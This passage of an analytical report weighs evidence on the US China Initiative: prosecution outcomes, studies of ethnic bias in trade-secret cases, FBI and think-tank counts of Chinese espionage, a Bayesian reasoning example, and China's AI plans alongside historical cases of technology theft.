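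Sources differ on how often the professors who were charged were convicted. According to Law360's *'Overheated'*, prosecutors had indicted nearly two dozen academics, mostly over paperwork or alleged false statements, and more of the cases had ended in dismissals than in convictions. Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, reports that almost all the professors in her study were convicted of some crime, though none was charged with economic espionage. The two sources probably cover different people and dates. A conviction for "some crime" could also be for a tax offense or a single false statement in a case that began with a much larger accusation.

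### How the department edited its own list

While the journalists were working, the Justice Department changed its public list of cases. The released emails show that on November 9, 2021, Raimondi, who had left the department, warned its deputy public affairs director, Wyn Hornbuckle, that an MIT Technology Review reporter had called. The reporter had noticed that only 17 of the 75 cases on the list were for economic espionage, and wanted to know why one concerned turtle trafficking. Raimondi was also surprised to see that case on the list.

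Five days later, Hornbuckle told colleagues to make changes as soon as possible. They were to add the new conviction of Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer, and remove the turtle case, which had "nothing to do with the PRC". He also wanted them to remove Hu's acquittal, the dismissed case of a former Cleveland Clinic researcher, and several dismissed cases against visiting scientists accused of lying about ties to the Chinese military. By MIT Technology Review's count, the department removed 39 defendants in all.

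The department told government auditors that it had removed errors and cases that ended in dismissal or acquittal from its list. It reasonably held that nobody should stay on a list of Chinese threats after a court has cleared them. It also kept the original press releases online, with notes about the outcomes. But removing failures while adding a success made the program look more accurate than it was, and anyone who calculated a conviction rate from the edited list would have overstated it.

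### Were cases against defendants with Chinese names weaker?

Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, tested for bias differently, by studying everyone he could find who had been charged under the Economic Espionage Act. Every charge under the Act alleges trade secret theft, so his data exclude research-integrity cases. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim 2018) used court records rather than press releases because prosecutors choose which cases to publicize. The 2021 update, produced with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, covers 276 defendants charged between 1996 and 2020.

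Court records rarely give a defendant's ethnicity, so Kim inferred it from names. He counted 137 defendants with Western names and 104 with Chinese ones. People of Chinese descent were 16 percent of defendants before 2009 and a majority afterward.

| Outcome | Chinese names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of false statements or a similar offense | 25% | 11% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 22% | 62% |
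| Denied bail | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Convicted but received only probation | 20% | 49% |
| Average sentence | 27 months | 12 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 83% | 51% |

Kim describes defendants in the first row as possibly innocent or "falsely accused". "Falsely accused" goes too far, since prosecutors sometimes drop charges because a judge has excluded evidence or a defendant has agreed to testify, as Kim acknowledges.

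His outcome figures also exclude unresolved cases, including those of 17 defendants who were abroad when prosecutors charged them. All but one were of Chinese descent. If all 17 were guilty, the Chinese figure in the first row would fall from 25 percent to roughly 21 percent, still nearly twice the Western figure.

The longer sentences are harder to interpret. Kim could not control for the value of what people stole, which strongly affects sentences under federal guidelines. Turbine designs may be worth more than the customer lists that feature in many domestic disputes. Kim also suggested that prosecutors might charge suspects with foreign ties early, on thinner evidence, because they fear the suspects will flee. That would produce more failed cases without any hostility toward Chinese people. But among 249 defendants released on bail, he found only one who fled, so the fear seems exaggerated.

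The study is weaker evidence about the China Initiative than people often assume. Prosecutors charged most of the defendants before the Initiative existed, and the change in who was charged came around 2009, so any bias predates the Initiative. The share of possibly innocent defendants was somewhat higher under the Trump administration, but the difference was generally not statistically significant.

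In *Red Scare?*, the economists Fang and Li (2021) tried to separate prejudice from real differences in offending. They collected 253 cases with 419 defendants, including companies, and used an outcome test, which compares how often cases against different groups fail. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against Chinese suspects than against others, cases against Chinese suspects should fail more often.

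*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, SCCEI's summary of research by Fang and Li, reports that defendants with Chinese names were 13.2 percent more likely to have their cases dismissed or to be acquitted. They faced 2.6 more counts on average, but courts found them guilty on fewer. American citizenship made no significant difference. Share prices of the alleged victim companies also reacted less when the defendant was of Chinese descent, which Fang and Li took as a sign that investors thought those cases less consequential.

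The outcome test assumes that the cases are equally hard to prove, but theft for a company in China leaves evidence where an American court cannot easily get it. A charge of economic espionage also requires proof of a connection to a foreign government, and 81 percent of the 31 people charged with it in Kim's sample were of Chinese descent. Prosecutors often charge both theft and economic espionage over the same files, so part of the gap in the number of counts comes from the choice of statute. Fang and Li got similar results when they looked only at borderline cases, which reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. The two studies make it likely that prosecutors set a lower bar for Chinese defendants on some charges, but they don't show whether the reason was ethnicity, a judgment about the Chinese state, or both.

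### The department's defense

Defenders of the Initiative can point out that much of the concealment was real. Lieber knew what he was hiding. A physics professor at West Virginia University pleaded guilty to fraud after requesting parental leave that he planned to spend working in China under Thousand Talents. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, was sentenced in 2021 to 37 months in prison for hiding Chinese funding and posts while using about $4 million in federal grants. A funding agency has good reason to care about such concealment even if no secret leaves the country, because it may be paying for work that belongs to someone else or for time the scientist spends elsewhere.

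The theft cases also produced solid convictions. Appeals courts upheld those of Yanjun Xu and Xiaorong You, and UMC pleaded guilty. But the numbers were modest. Two years into the program, the department reported more than ten trade-secret cases with an alleged link to China and three guilty pleas in the previous year, according to a review reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. Demers defended the results to Axios in January 2021.

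Matthew Olsen, Demers's successor, ended the program on February 23, 2022, after a review of about three months. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. He accepted that grouping cases under a country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

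In the speech, Olsen called the review "forward-looking" and said its main question was whether the program still suited the department's needs. He described no audit of old charging decisions and did not answer Kim's figures, so the speech was not a finding that there was no bias, though people sometimes treat it as one. But he did change how prosecutors handle research cases. His division would supervise the cases closely and weigh the evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national or economic security, and a scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges. Intent and materiality were the right elements to scrutinize more closely, since Hu's case failed on intent and Tao's last conviction failed on materiality.

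### Do the weak research cases discredit the theft cases?

The criticisms of the cases against Hu and Tao mostly do not apply to trade-secret theft cases, because prosecutors have to prove different things. They need a secret, evidence that the defendant took it and, usually, a company willing to explain in court why it mattered. Only 3 percent of the cases in Kim's sample involved secrets from research institutions, so the theft cases mostly arose outside the academic world in which Hu and Tao worked. About three quarters of the defendants with Chinese names in resolved cases were convicted of something more serious than a false statement. Some innocent people do plead guilty to avoid the risk of a long sentence, but that is very unlikely to explain most of those convictions.

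There is more reason to doubt the claim that a thief was working for Beijing. The department had the same incentive in theft cases as in the research cases, since a Chinese connection turned an ordinary offense into a national security success. Prosecutors failed to prove a state link in several of the cases described earlier. They proved theft but not espionage against Hanjuan Jin and Linwei Ding, and Ding's judge openly suspected selective charging. Jin's case predates the Initiative and Ding's came after it, so the tendency does not depend on the program. The courts upheld the state link in other cases, including Xu's and You's, so the claim has to be judged case by case.

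These prosecutions are awkward evidence of China's intentions. American courts have mostly confirmed that thefts happened, but they have less consistently confirmed a connection to the Chinese government, which is the part that bears on intent.

### Scientists who left

The Initiative also affected scientists who were never charged. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about the foreign ties of hundreds of researchers, most of them of Chinese descent. *Science* reported that 54 had lost their jobs by June 2020. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts whose office charged both Lieber and Chen, welcomed the alarm the letters caused, saying "you want a little bit of fear out there" to make people take the problem seriously.

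Surveys suggest that the China Initiative frightened many scientists of Chinese descent. In 2021 researchers at the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at leading American universities. About half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and that 45 percent of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving would not necessarily do so.

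The same researchers also looked at publications, and counted a scientist as having left when the address on their papers changed from an American one to a foreign one. Departures of experienced scientists of Chinese descent rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share who went to China rose from 48 to 67 percent. The increase began well before 2018 but accelerated afterward. The Initiative is one possible reason, along with the pandemic, visa restrictions and much better laboratories in China.

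Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang studied the work of people who stayed. They compared American life scientists who had coauthored papers with colleagues in China to those whose foreign coauthors were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began in 2018, citations to the first group's work fell relative to the second group's. The comparison is useful because both groups worked in the same American system and lived through the same pandemic.

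These findings make it harder to use returning scientists as evidence of Chinese ambition. A chemist who left Ohio for Shanghai in 2021 may have moved because of a generous offer, fear of the FBI, or both. These motives cannot be separated in the study described earlier that found a steep rise in elite returnees up to 2022. Evidence from before 2018 is less ambiguous, because the China Initiative did not yet exist and so could not have driven out the Young Thousand Talents recruits of 2011 to 2013.

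Gary Locke, a former American ambassador to Beijing, recalled in a letter published with Kim's study that American officials drove out the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen during the Red Scare of the 1950s. Qian went to China in 1955 and became the father of its rocket program. Lieber is a more recent example. After the US convicted him for hiding a part-time job in China, he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

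### After the Initiative

Olsen replaced the program with a Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. He still said that China "stands apart" from the others, and lawyers at Dechert concluded that the Initiative continued in substance. Little changed for companies with secrets to protect. The main change was for academics, because prosecutors brought far fewer new cases over disclosure forms and left more of the problem to funding agencies.

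In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep advanced technology, including AI and advanced chips, from hostile governments. It brings prosecutors together with export-control investigators. It started with 14 US attorney's offices, whereas Demers had wanted all 94 to take part in the China Initiative. One of its early cases was against Weibao Wang, the Apple engineer who flew to Guangzhou, and the Justice Department credited it with coordinating Ding's prosecution.

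The Strike Force is better designed than the Initiative because it starts from a technology rather than a nationality. Prosecutors still overreached with the espionage charges against Ding.

Republicans in Congress have tried to revive the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, with several of Sessions's goals, including the one about university researchers. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. Supporters reintroduced the proposal in 2025, and House appropriators endorsed a revival in a report on the department's budget. Academics and civil-rights groups campaigned against both efforts. The debate continued at the select committee's hearing in June 2026, more than four years after Olsen ended the program.

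## What counts of espionage cases can and cannot show

Most individual prosecutions reveal little about what Beijing wanted, so people who believe that China runs a campaign against American technology often cite totals instead. In a summary of threats from China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) quoted Christopher Wray, who said as FBI director in January 2022 that the bureau opened a new case to counter Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours. A think tank and a retired intelligence officer have also published large collections of cases. What these totals show depends on what the compilers counted and how they decided whether the Chinese state was involved.

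### The CSIS survey

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects public reports of Chinese espionage against the United States. Its *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022) listed 152 incidents. The latest edition lists 224 but ends in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether Chinese theft increased in response to the AI advances that followed. Few of the entries concern AI, and two of those are the cases of the Apple engineers Xiaolang Zhang and Jizhong Chen.

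CSIS left out of its count thefts from American companies in China, most smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. It included covert political influence and hacking, which makes up 46 percent of the incidents. Of the incidents where its researchers could identify the actor and the intent, 49 percent directly involved Chinese military or government employees and 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens.

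The researchers made these judgments from public reports and did not require a conviction. One entry states that Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge conspired to steal chip designs from NetLogic, although neither was convicted. Another concerns an engineer who planned to take an American paint company's secrets to the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese company. Several people, including Yanjun Xu, Ji Chaoqun and Hao Zhang, appear twice because CSIS made one entry for the arrest or charge and another for the conviction. The total is therefore closer to a count of news events than of separate operations.

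Even the 49 percent does not measure state direction, because military hackers may have been working for themselves. CSIS says that some Chinese military units appeared to be stealing commercial technology for personal gain, and trading it to private companies for cash or favors, until Xi Jinping cracked down on them.

The survey's best evidence of state control is the sharp drop in reported incidents after Xi and President Obama agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage by government entities. The number recovered within a year. Independent thieves had no reason to pause because of a diplomatic agreement, so the drop suggests that officials controlled a good deal of the activity. It could also mean that hackers hid their work better for a while, or that the US government was slower to accuse China when relations had improved.

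### Nicholas Eftimiades's collection

Nicholas Eftimiades worked for the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency before he retired and built a database of Chinese espionage cases. He analyzed 595 of them in *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (2020). The database had grown to 855 cases by February 2025 (Cooper, *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil*, 2025) and to about 900 by April (SpyCast, *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases*, 2025).

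Eftimiades decided for himself which cases had a link to the state. He described the 595 as collection efforts that the Chinese Communist Party "sanctioned and abetted". That makes the set useful for studying methods, but using it to prove that the party was behind most thefts is circular, because Eftimiades had already judged the party's role when he chose the cases.

Cooper reports that Eftimiades attributes half of the 855 cases to the MSS and almost 30 percent to the military. The remaining fifth or so covers state-owned enterprises, universities, front companies and others. In 2020, Eftimiades attributed about 23 percent to employees of state-owned enterprises alone, so either the mix of cases changed or he now sorts them differently.

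Of the 595 cases, 435 (73 percent) involved technology or information that Chinese policy documents had named as goals. Eftimiades saw this as a sign that open policy and secret collection have the same aims. The match would be stronger evidence if the documents were narrower. They include Made in China 2025 and a national Five-Year Plan, which together cover much of advanced industry, so even a thief with no official contacts would often take something on the list. Such a thief might also choose a listed technology deliberately, because Chinese investors and local governments fund the technologies the plans prioritize.

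In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, the economists Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 incidents in which someone stole or tried to steal a company's proprietary information. They attributed 129 of them, or 79 percent, to China. Semiconductors were the most frequent target. Of the targeted industries, 88 percent had both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 percent of industries in general. This is some evidence that the thieves chose their targets for strategic reasons, although companies in such industries probably also have more secrets worth stealing.

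When Kao and Tadepalli attribute an incident to China, they mean only that China stood to benefit. They could not identify a company behind most of the incidents, partly because many suspects meant to found their own start-ups. They also drew on earlier lists by CSIS, Andrew Kim and the MIT Technology Review journalists, so agreement among these collections partly reflects shared cases.

### The FBI's figures

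The FBI's best-known figure comes from Wray's July 2020 talk at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published as *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party* (Mead and Wray, 2020). Wray said the FBI was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every 10 hours, which works out to about 876 cases a year. Almost half of the bureau's nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases were related to China.

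The FBI opens a case on suspicion, long before any court sees the evidence, and decides whether to call it China-related. Wray counted more than 1,000 China-related investigations into actual or attempted technology theft and more than 1,000 of other kinds.

That breakdown probably explains why the FBI's count of active China cases appeared to double between February and June 2020. At one new case every 10 hours, the bureau would have opened about 300 cases in four months, not the 1,000 added to the count. Officials had most likely begun to include the other kinds of case.

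Wray also said that economic espionage cases linked to China had risen by about 1,300 percent in a decade, to about 14 times the earlier number. He did not give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 5 cases to 70 or from 50 to 700.

By January 2022, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Wray cited over 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. The rate of one new case every 12 hours equals 730 a year, slightly slower than in 2020.

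The table lists these rates alongside counts of people and cases that became public. One row comes from the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank that identified 1,485 people who committed state or commercial espionage on American soil from 1990 through 2019. Cato reported separately that 276 of them spied for China.

| What was counted | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New FBI counterintelligence cases related to China | Mid-2020 | One every 10 hours | About 876 |
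| New FBI cases against Chinese intelligence operations | January 2022 | One every 12 hours | About 730 |
| People charged under the China Initiative | November 2018 to late 2021 | 148 | About 49 |
| China Initiative cases | Same | 77 | About 26 |
| China Initiative cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | Same | 19 | About 6 |
| Identified spies for China | 1990 to 2019 | 276 | About 9 |

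In 2020, the FBI was opening roughly 34 China-related investigations for every case that prosecutors brought under the China Initiative. This ratio is rough because the journalists who counted the prosecutions may have missed some, and because charges come well after an investigation begins. With about 2,400 investigations open and 876 new ones a year, an average investigation would last between two and three years, so many of the 2020 charges came from investigations that began when the FBI was opening fewer. But even if the FBI had been opening only a quarter as many at that time, prosecutors would have brought about one case for every nine investigations.

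### What happened to the cases without charges

At the rates Wray gave, the FBI would have opened at least 1,100 China-related cases between July 2020 and January 2022, yet the number of active cases stayed somewhere above 2,000. If the two totals cover the same kinds of case, agents must have closed roughly as many as they opened, and most of the closed cases led to no public charge.

Counterintelligence officers may avoid prosecuting a suspect because a trial could expose their sources. They often want to learn what a foreign service is looking for, so they may prefer to watch the suspect or recruit him, as the FBI did with GE's David Zheng in the Yanjun Xu case.

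The government can also stop a suspected spy without a trial. *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2026), the FBI director's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports 62 removals of foreign intelligence threats from the country "this year in our China program alone". These people would not appear in a count of convictions. But removing a foreigner does not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so outsiders cannot tell from the figure how many of the 62 were spies.

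Other investigations begin with weak leads. The FBI investigated Anming Hu for espionage and found none, and an agent who checks a tip about a visiting student may close the file after a few interviews. The FBI does not publish how many of its cases end this way. Without that number, the 876 cases opened a year could include hundreds of real operations that agents dealt with quietly, or far fewer real operations and many false alarms.

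More recent figures are harder to use. Patel reported a 42 percent increase in counterintelligence arrests in 2025 but gave no base number. *FBI Data Reveal Historic Uptick In Arrests Amid 'Full-Scale Reset' Of Agency* (Gillmore, 2026), published in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, reported that counterespionage work had caught 41 people "from China" in 2025. It did not say whether this meant their nationality or the country they worked for. Patel's May 2026 testimony also counted the espionage conviction of Linwei Ding among the FBI's achievements, three months before the judge set it aside.

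### Which cases become visible

The number of espionage cases depends partly on where investigators look. The Economic Espionage Act grew partly out of suspicions about France, which wanted a computer industry to rival America's, and Kao and Tadepalli note that enforcement turned toward China only in the 2000s. China's own conduct surely explains part of that change, but a bureau that assigns more agents to China will find more Chinese cases even if the number of thefts stays the same. Kim found that the Justice Department announces charges more often when the defendant has a Chinese name, which adds Chinese cases to lists like CSIS's that depend on public reports. CSIS acknowledges that its numbers may have grown after 2009 because people paid more attention and the US government became less reluctant to name China.

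The same effect can now lower the number of cases. The FBI's counterintelligence teams have lost up to half their staff in some offices, according to *FBI counterintelligence squads are now severely understaffed, as threats only grow* (Lucas, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster NPR. *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) attributes the cuts to the Trump administration's focus on violent crime and immigration. The Bulwark, a news and opinion site, reported that Patel had reassigned nearly a quarter of all agents to immigration enforcement. A letter from Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office cites current and former FBI employees who said such transfers had stopped several critical investigations. A fall in the number of Chinese cases in 2027 would not by itself show that China is spying less.

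Many thefts never appear in any count. A company may not notice that an engineer copied its files, or may keep quiet to protect its share price or its business in China. Thefts inside China are largely beyond the reach of American investigators. Eftimiades ended his 2020 article by asking whether his 595 cases were 90 percent or 10 percent of the total. Nobody outside the Chinese government can answer that, and even the government may not know about thefts by private actors.

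The hidden cases probably differ from the visible ones. Ding aroused suspicion by presenting his start-up in public while he still worked for Google, whereas a trained intelligence officer would try to avoid attention. Court records therefore probably overrepresent amateurs, which would make Chinese theft seem to be private more often than it is. But once investigators find a professional, they have more reason to pursue him, and Eftimiades had more reason to include him. These effects would bias the counts in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

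The question of intent therefore remains open even if, as is often said, a count underestimates Chinese espionage. If the true number of thefts were ten times as high, the state might have ordered nearly all of the uncounted ones or hardly any.

### How much one case should change a belief

ITIF, the think tank whose broad view of Chinese technology theft came up earlier, treats hacking, insider theft and research collaboration as parts of one "elaborate espionage ecosystem" that Beijing operates. Suppose someone wants to test a narrower version of that claim, that China's central government directs a campaign to steal American AI technology. Bayes' rule gives the right size of the update:

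odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there is a campaign ÷ probability of the evidence if there is not)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the person is 50 percent confident that there is a campaign, which is odds of 1 to 1. The person then learns that a Chinese engineer took AI files to found a start-up in Shanghai. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 95 percent if there is a campaign. It is still 90 percent if there isn't, because thousands of engineers change jobs and some of them steal. Dividing 95 by 90 gives about 1.06, so the odds become 1.06 to 1 and the person's confidence rises from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

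Suppose prosecutors instead publish messages in which an MSS officer tells an engineer which AI chip design to copy. The chance of such messages is 40 percent with a campaign and 4 percent without one, because a provincial officer might act on his own even without a campaign. The messages are therefore 10 times as likely with a campaign, so confidence that there is one rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent would move to about 71 percent after the messages but only to about 21 percent after the start-up case.

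The Xu case is evidence of the second kind, but it concerns jet engines, so it should raise confidence in an AI campaign much less.

The absence of a case is also evidence. If published instructions would appear 40 percent of the time with a campaign and 4 percent of the time without one, their absence should lower confidence that a campaign exists from 50 percent to about 38 percent. No American court case about AI has yet included such instructions. People who think Chinese officers are too careful to leave a trace can reasonably give that absence less weight.

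Multiplying the ratios from a long list of cases can overstate the evidence for a campaign. Fifty start-up cases, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise confidence from 50 percent to about 94 percent, higher than the officer's messages did. But that calculation treats each case as independent evidence, when many could have the same cause, such as a larger FBI squad in San Francisco. It also depends heavily on a ratio that nobody knows well. If the true ratio were 1.00, the fifty cases would be no evidence for or against a campaign.

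### The figures that would help most

The most useful missing number is how often departing engineers steal trade secrets, wherever they go next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100 engineers who leave American AI companies takes valuable files, and that 1,000 a year leave for Chinese companies. We would then expect about ten thefts a year connected to China without any government involvement. Forty a year would need further explanation, but state direction would be only one possibility. Another is that engineers moving to Shanghai might steal more often because they have less to fear from an American court than those moving across Silicon Valley.

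Existing estimates of espionage rates compare Chinese immigrants with the wrong group. Based on the Cato Institute's figures, someone born in China was about 16 times as likely as the average person in the United States to be identified as a spy in a given year (about 1 in 404,000, compared with 1 in 6.5 million). But Chinese immigrants are much more likely than the general population to work in laboratories and technology companies, where they have access to secrets. A fair comparison would be between Chinese-born engineers and other engineers with similar jobs and access.

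It would also help to know how often stolen files reach a government body. Kao and Tadepalli judged 126 of their 164 incidents successful, but they counted an incident as successful if the information reached any intended recipient, which could be a competitor, a university or the thief's own company.

The FBI could also help answer this question without naming any suspects. It could publish how many China-related cases it opens and closes each year, how many it closes because the suspicion proved unfounded, and how many concern AI. Comparing the change in AI cases after ChatGPT's release with the change in other industries, and with the number of agents assigned to AI cases, would show whether theft of AI technology had really sped up.

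## Telling a race from ordinary technology acquisition

Knowing when Chinese officials act, what they ask for and how much extra they will pay to get it sooner would be more useful for judging Beijing's intent than an exact count of stolen AI files, which would not settle the question.

### Four signs of a race

- Pace: a racing state's spending, recruitment and deadlines should jump soon after American breakthroughs such as ChatGPT, and not only after American export bans.
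- Targets: frontier AI, and the chips and people it depends on, should come ahead of other industries.
- Tasking: national leaders should assign the work and put someone in charge of it.
- Cost: a racing state should pay extra for speed, for example by funding several teams to solve the same problem, or by building data centers before anyone has ordered their services. A country that is catching up can often wait until a technology gets cheaper.

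Racing involves reacting to a rival, so the most important evidence of a race is that a government changes its pace in response to one. Assigning tasks and paying for speed are weaker evidence, because governments also do both when they fear a blockade or want faster growth.

### The case for a deliberate strategy

In 2013 William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, American specialists who worked mainly from Chinese-language sources, published *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a book arguing that China acquires foreign technology according to a plan. Munoz's review of the same title, in a CIA journal, quotes their description of "a deliberate, state-sponsored project" to avoid the costs of research. They concluded that "there is nothing like it in the world."

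Most of the system the book describes operates in the open. Beijing encourages multinational companies to do research in China. Chinese diplomats support engineers' associations in the United States, which look for new technology and find Chinese customers for it. A state agency keeps a database of foreign specialists, and about 440,000 foreign experts worked in China each year. A 1991 Chinese manual on collecting defense technology, which anyone could buy, advised readers to piece together secrets from public documents. Munoz calls the title misleading because so much of the book is not about espionage.

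This openness strengthens the claim that there is a plan, because researchers could read the policies instead of inferring them from a few trials. But it also makes the plan look less sinister, because hosting a foreign laboratory or hiring a consultant is legal and common. The book appeared four years before China's national AI plan and nine years before ChatGPT, so the project it describes cannot have begun as a response to American progress in AI.

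Hannas later edited a collection with the journalist Didi Kirsten Tatlow, *China's Quest for Foreign Technology: Beyond Espionage*. Its opening chapter, "Chinese Technology Transfer" by Hannas and Chang, traces the practice further back, to the mid-nineteenth century, when China had lost a series of wars to imperial powers and wanted their technology but not their institutions. China sent 120 students to the United States in 1872, relied on Soviet help in the 1950s, and set up a system for collecting foreign technical documents in 1956. Hannas and Chang argue that these habits are so old that foreign governments have had little effect on them.

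If they are right, China's acquisition of technology is deliberate but not a race in the strict sense. The practice has continued through an empire, a republic and Mao's rule, so American AI is not needed to explain it. Hannas and Tatlow, the book's editors, write in *Conclusion* that many of the transfers are legal, and that borrowing, theft and domestic research together let China keep "parity or near-parity with advanced countries". A country could want parity without trying to lead.

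### What the national plans say

The best documentary evidence for racing is the AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and promises to build "China's first-mover advantage". Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030 (from about $21 billion to $140 billion).

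The State Council justified the plan partly by writing that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy and were trying to seize the initiative. The White House had published an AI strategy in October 2016. In May 2017, two months before the plan came out, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the world's top Go player in a match in China. The plan therefore combines an aim to lead with a reaction to rivals, which is close to the definition of racing.

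Other passages are about catching up. The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading AI specialists. It also wanted AI to help with problems unrelated to any rival, such as slower growth and an aging population.

The State Council told officials to use Thousand Talents and other existing programs to strengthen AI. Officials were to recruit leading scientists in machine learning, self-driving cars and robotics, if necessary through part-time arrangements such as joint projects and technical advice. The central government was directing the programs toward AI, but it was telling officials to hire people, not to steal from their employers.

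Plans like this are partly promotional. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* warns that the plan is "packed with vagaries and grandiose ambitions", as such documents typically are, but says it also contains real signals.

The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, relies more on training people at home. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, universities are to give AI and chips unprecedented attention when they plan new courses. The government also promises better support for people recruited overseas and "a high-technology talent immigration system", but these promises cover technology in general, not just AI.

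Press coverage made the plan sound more like a race than it does in translation. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China had pledged "extraordinary measures" to help it lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In EUCLERA's translation, the government promises "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The plan discusses AI separately, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The measures are still connected to AI, because AI depends on chips, but the plan introduces them as a remedy for "weak links in industrial and supply chains", which sounds more like worry about being cut off from supplies than an attempt to win a race.

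### How other countries caught up

CSET introduced a podcast with four contributors to *Beyond Espionage* by asking whether China's conduct is nefarious "or just typical behavior of an upwardly mobile nation". Earlier industrial powers copied and stole technology, sometimes with official encouragement.

Britain copied foreign technology before it led the world in textiles. In the 1710s John Lombe studied Italian silk-throwing machines, whose design the Italians guarded, and his half-brother Thomas used the knowledge to build a mill in Derby. Parliament later rewarded Thomas with £14,000.

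Britain then tried to stop others from doing the same. It banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States, having memorized the designs. Within about a year he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. According to his first biographer, Slater had read that the Pennsylvania legislature had paid a bounty for a cotton machine, so in the terms used here, his departure was state-encouraged. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed that the federal government also reward people who brought in foreign inventions.

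The closest parallel to the Chinese cases comes from Japan. In 1982 FBI agents posing as consultants in Silicon Valley caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric buying secrets about IBM's newest mainframes. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year and paid a $10,000 fine. Korean companies bought much of their early know-how. Samsung, for example, licensed a memory-chip design from Micron in 1983. But in 2015 another Korean company, Kolon, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal DuPont's methods for making Kevlar, the fiber used in body armor, and agreed to pay $360 million.

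These examples show that theft by a country's companies is poor evidence of a race, but some of these countries may still have been racing. In the early 1970s Japan's industry ministry grouped the country's computer makers into teams and subsidized them to compete with IBM's new System/370. Because the government was reacting to a rival's product, Japan could have been both catching up and racing, at least in computers. The comparison with China also leaves out scale. Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi claimed that no other country had a system like China's, and a few famous thefts cannot refute that.

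### Thefts with no Chinese recipient

Trade secret theft is also common between companies that have nothing to do with China. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015 and left the company the next month. He founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber soon bought. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, and in August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

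Levandowski and Linwei Ding both took files from Google's AI-related projects and founded companies in the same field. The Chinese connection led to harsher charges, since only Ding faced economic espionage counts, but not to a harsher sentence. Ding received a year less a day, and Levandowski about six months more. Two cases cannot establish bias, and prosecutors had some evidence that Ding was courting state customers, while Levandowski's buyer was in San Francisco.

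American AI companies now accuse one another of similar conduct. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI engineers to obtain the company's source code and its methods for building data centers quickly. OpenAI denied the allegation. A lawsuit is much weaker evidence than a guilty plea, but the information OpenAI allegedly sought resembles what Ding took.

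A Taiwanese case led to far longer sentences. Chen Li-ming, a former engineer at the chipmaker TSMC, joined the Taiwan subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked two former colleagues for confidential information, including secrets about the etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometer chips. He wanted to help his new employer win more orders from TSMC. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in April 2026, according to Newsday.

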